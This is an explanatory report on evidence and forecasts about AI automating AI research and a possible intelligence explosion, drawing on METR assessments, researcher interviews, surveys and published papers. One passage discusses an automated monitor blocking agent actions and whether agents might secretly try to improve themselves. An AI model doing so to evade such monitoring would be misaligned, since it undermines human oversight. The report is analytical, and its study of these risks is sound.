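In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam argued that trends were flat, with no sign of the acceleration that a self-improvement loop should produce. METR's data weaken this argument because the acceleration is clearest in models the public could not see. OpenAI's later figures for its own research tasks also look more like growth than a plateau. But Naam's separate point that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in a real laboratory remains a problem for AECI.

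*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls the assessment's central finding significant, but similarly cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so progress on them may speed up without a matching gain in research judgement. Epoch AI found a pattern like this in an earlier study of four measures of capability. Progress had accelerated on three, around the time that developers introduced models trained to reason at length. It had not accelerated on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have concentrated on this kind of setup, although it had too little earlier data to be sure of detecting a change.

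METR shares the concern and says the estimate may be too high, partly because AECI focuses on tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that the estimate could also be too low, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Revenue is one way to measure progress outside benchmarks, because customers pay for work they find useful. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total, which can make combined growth speed up even if neither company's growth does. For example, if one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another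 earns $10 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second. Todd thought the important question was whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it was the larger company.

Ball accepts that AI is speeding up research, but he thinks the recursion is weak and driven by inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but running tens of thousands of agents also takes chips. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from paying to run more agents, the pace might stop rising once the company could no longer increase that spending.

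The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding models rose 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. Any later growth on that scale would have to come from more chips or more efficient models. More efficient models would create a feedback loop, since the same chips could support more research. Buying more chips depends on money, factories and electricity, which expand much more slowly.

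Ball's description is consistent with Cotra's calculation, since weak recursion can be fast. Ball and Cotra disagree more about what is likely to happen next than about what has happened so far.

### What this means for ordinary systems

The loop at Anthropic runs on general-purpose models. The company gave them access to research code and chips and told them what to work on. It did not have to build a seed AI, a system designed specifically to improve itself.

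The evidence from inside AI companies shows what happens when people assign models to AI research. It does not support the view that a model with an ordinary goal will decide to improve itself. An agent whose assigned job is to improve AI has little reason to attempt the same thing secretly. In August, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents, or about one in 47,000. That figure covers every kind of blocked action, so it doesn't show how often agents tried to improve themselves.

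The evidence suggests that recursive self-improvement can't be ruled out in general-purpose systems just because nobody designed them for it. How a company uses a model matters more than how the model was designed.

A company may use a model to help develop its successor for months before the public can use either of them, and people outside the company may not find out until much later. METR's review of the July models came out in November, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two more.

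## What researchers and forecasters expect

Much of the evidence about self-improvement is inside AI companies, so outsiders rely partly on the judgement of people who work there or study the field closely. Their forecasts range from an intelligence explosion in 2027 to human-level AI in the 2040s or later. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

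### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the most detailed account of researchers' reasoning. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits.

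The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, participants doubted for technical reasons that growth would be explosive.

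Seventeen researchers described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about whether current methods could take AI to that last stage. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. One professor, however, saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student.

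Participants most often named computing power as a bottleneck (11 interviews), followed by data (five). Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One company researcher considered that ability the critical threshold, arguing that once a model can reliably rank its own answers, human time stops being a constraint. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed in a similar way, dropping sensible hypotheses too early.

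Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on secrecy expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. METR's account of unreleased models at Anthropic fits the more common expectation, at least for the months before a release.

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be included, so these numbers are not a poll of the profession. A single researcher identified the themes, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the comparisons between groups.

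### Larger surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. It asked whether this argument is broadly right (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

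In the 2022 round, 54% of those who answered this question gave the argument more than a 40% chance of being right, compared with 51% in 2016. Researchers were closely divided both times, despite rapid progress in AI between the two surveys.

They did not necessarily give an intelligence explosion a 40% or 50% chance. The argument starts from the point where AI already does nearly all research, and someone could accept it while expecting that point to be a century away. It also concerns technology as a whole, where progress may depend on factories and clinical trials. AI software could improve ten times as fast without the same speedup in technology as a whole.

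AI Impacts also asks when AI will reach human level, in two ways. One question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other asks when it will be possible to automate every occupation. The combined answers give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

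AI Impacts published the newest survey figures, from December 2024, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the forecast dates for machines doing every task and machines doing every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI research is an occupation, so a forecaster estimating when recursive self-improvement could start might get answers half a century apart from the same profession, depending on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

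The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. It probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues where the team looked for participants. The answers also predate Anthropic's first coding agent and nearly all the evidence from inside AI companies.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, came closer to asking about takeoff speed. Its median estimates were a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years. That would be a slow takeoff by the standards of the current debate, which is about months or years.

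The most recent survey is a small one by Cybernews, a technology news site, which questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said that this already exists and another 21.4% expected it within two years. Another 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen.

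Only 5.9% thought that superintelligence already exists, so at least three quarters of those who believed recursive self-improvement had begun did not think it had produced superintelligence. They may have had something like Ball's weak recursion in mind, and their answers provide little evidence about whether self-improvement will be rapid.

### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

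Their main claim is that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes indirect. They give no probability. They are more confident about automation, and write that AI is on track to do most AI R&D within a few years, "and possibly all of it".

They calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation:

1. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives an r of about 1.4.
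2. At that value, each doubling of software quality makes the next one take about 76% as long.
3. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.
4. After eight or nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. This takes about 17 months in all, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

The result holds only if r stays at that level and no other bottleneck appears. For two of the three fields, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Even with a smaller error, such that each doubling took 93% as long as the last instead of 76%, a tenfold acceleration would take about five years, and the software would probably reach its limits first.

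The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, so it tends to overstate the speed of progress. But it also leaves out the growth in the research workforce when AI takes over, which could be enormous. Chan and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and his co-authors allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would need no more compute to run than today's models.

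The paper's best-known date comes from "tentative extrapolations" of METR's time horizons, which suggest that AI will be able to do AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The extrapolations used a doubling time of about three months, but the conclusion also holds at four. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours in early 2026, and doubling every four months would bring that to about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work, by June 2028.

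The starting point matters more. In October 2026, agents had an even chance of completing OpenAI research tasks that take a little over two hours. If that length also doubled every four months, it would reach only about a week and a half of work by mid-2028. Whether the date is plausible therefore depends largely on whether METR's tasks or OpenAI's are more like the work a self-improvement loop needs.

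A paper signed by Hinton, Pachocki and Clark is useful evidence that people well beyond one company or school of thought take the possibility of rapid recursive self-improvement seriously. It is less useful as a forecast, because people with such different views can agree on a warning more easily than on a numerical estimate. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies. They see a "real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, but add that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress.

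### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, mainly by automating AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, although he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. By August 2025 his median for human-level AI was the end of 2029.

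The AI Futures Project then rebuilt its model. One of the main milestones is the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

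METR's November assessment suggests that AI had already greatly sped up progress at Anthropic while people still directed the research. The group's forecasts had become slightly earlier by August, and after METR's report Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi judged the acceleration to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

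Kokotajlo can reasonably revise his forecast in response to such evidence. But his central date has moved about two years later and then back again since the start of 2025, so a forecast of 2027 should have a margin of error of at least a couple of years. METR's report supports the early part of the scenario much better than the later part, in which the acceleration compounds until it produces superintelligence.

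Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, has become alarmed about the near term. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that the world is on course for a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. This is consistent with his earlier views, because such a disaster does not require an intelligence explosion. The magazine reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

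### A case for slower progress

Naam bases his scepticism on what companies report about their own work. According to the forecasts he criticises, by 2027 AI should be able to complete tasks that would take people years. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but evidence of this kind could show that the fast forecasts are wrong. Naam also says that many forecasts by the people he criticises were "stunningly accurate".

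### Different questions and different conditions

The figures that appear in debates about an intelligence explosion are easy to mistake for rival estimates of the same thing. They differ in what they predict and in what they take for granted:

| Source | What it concerns | What it assumes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, in Playtech | Recursive self-improvement exists, or will within two years | Nothing further | 47.6% of respondents agree |
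| AI Impacts, 2022 | Technology progresses over ten times as fast within five years | AI does nearly all research and development | 54% give the argument more than a 40% chance |
| Eth and Davidson | Progress in AI software accelerates | AI does all AI research, chips stay fixed and people do not intervene | 30% to 60% |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | AI progress accelerates and sustains itself | Compute and human labour stay fixed, and past trends are a good guide | 49% of simulations |
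| Davidson and Houlden | Ten years of AI progress in one year | AI has taken over AI research and compute stays fixed | About 20% |
| Chan and co-authors | AI progress becomes ten times as fast | Full automation, r stays high and there are no other bottlenecks | About 1.5 years, with no probability |
| Kokotajlo, in Mother Jones | An intelligence explosion happens | Nothing further | 2027 |

The first row is a count of people, the third is a personal probability, and the fourth is a count of model runs. The simulation result of 49% means that about half the combinations of inputs led to an intelligence explosion. That result is only as reliable as the choice of inputs, and uncertainty about one input, the rate of efficiency progress, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

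Two forecasters can agree about what happens once AI can do AI research and still give very different odds of an accelerating loop that starts by 2030. Suppose both accept 45%, the middle of Eth and Davidson's range, but one gives full automation of AI research by 2030 a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%. Under the same assumptions about chips and human intervention, the first should put the chance of such a loop at about 22% and the second at 4.5%.

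### How much the forecasts are worth

People inside AI companies have the best information. A former AI company researcher told Field and colleagues that people there remember the earlier arguments against rapid progress, which "just turned out to be false". But belief in rapid progress is a reason to join such a company, and investors like to hear about it. University researchers face the opposite pressure. One participant said that academics who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another described scepticism as part of academic culture. A forecaster can therefore dismiss either group's views by pointing to its incentives, without examining the evidence.

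Some statements run partly against the interests of the people making them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support tools for slowing down their own industry. This makes it less likely that they were simply promoting their products, although warning that a product may become dangerously powerful can also advertise it.

Much of the apparent agreement among people who expect fast progress comes from a few shared sources. The AI Futures Project originally based its model on METR's time horizons, Chan and colleagues extrapolated the same series, and several participants in Field and colleagues' study cited it. Davidson and Eth helped write both the September paper and Forethought's estimates. The community is also small, and Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married.

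A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but if METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real research, many of these forecasts will be wrong together.

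The record of past forecasts gives some support to those who expect fast progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, getting earlier in every round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical, so changes in wording cannot explain much of the shift. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, later evidence should move their dates in either direction about equally often. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that respondents have been slow to adjust, though three revisions are too few to prove it. AI also did well at the mathematics Olympiad sooner than Christiano expected.

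Forecasts of when machines will match people have been worse, usually by being too early, going back to Good's guess that it would happen in 1978. Researchers can make both errors at once, underestimating how soon AI will pass a particular test and overestimating how much passing it will change. Anyone who has learned to expect faster progress on benchmarks should therefore expect AI to do well-specified research tasks sooner. The same record gives much less reason to think it more likely that AI will learn to choose good research directions, or that each improvement will make the next one come sooner.
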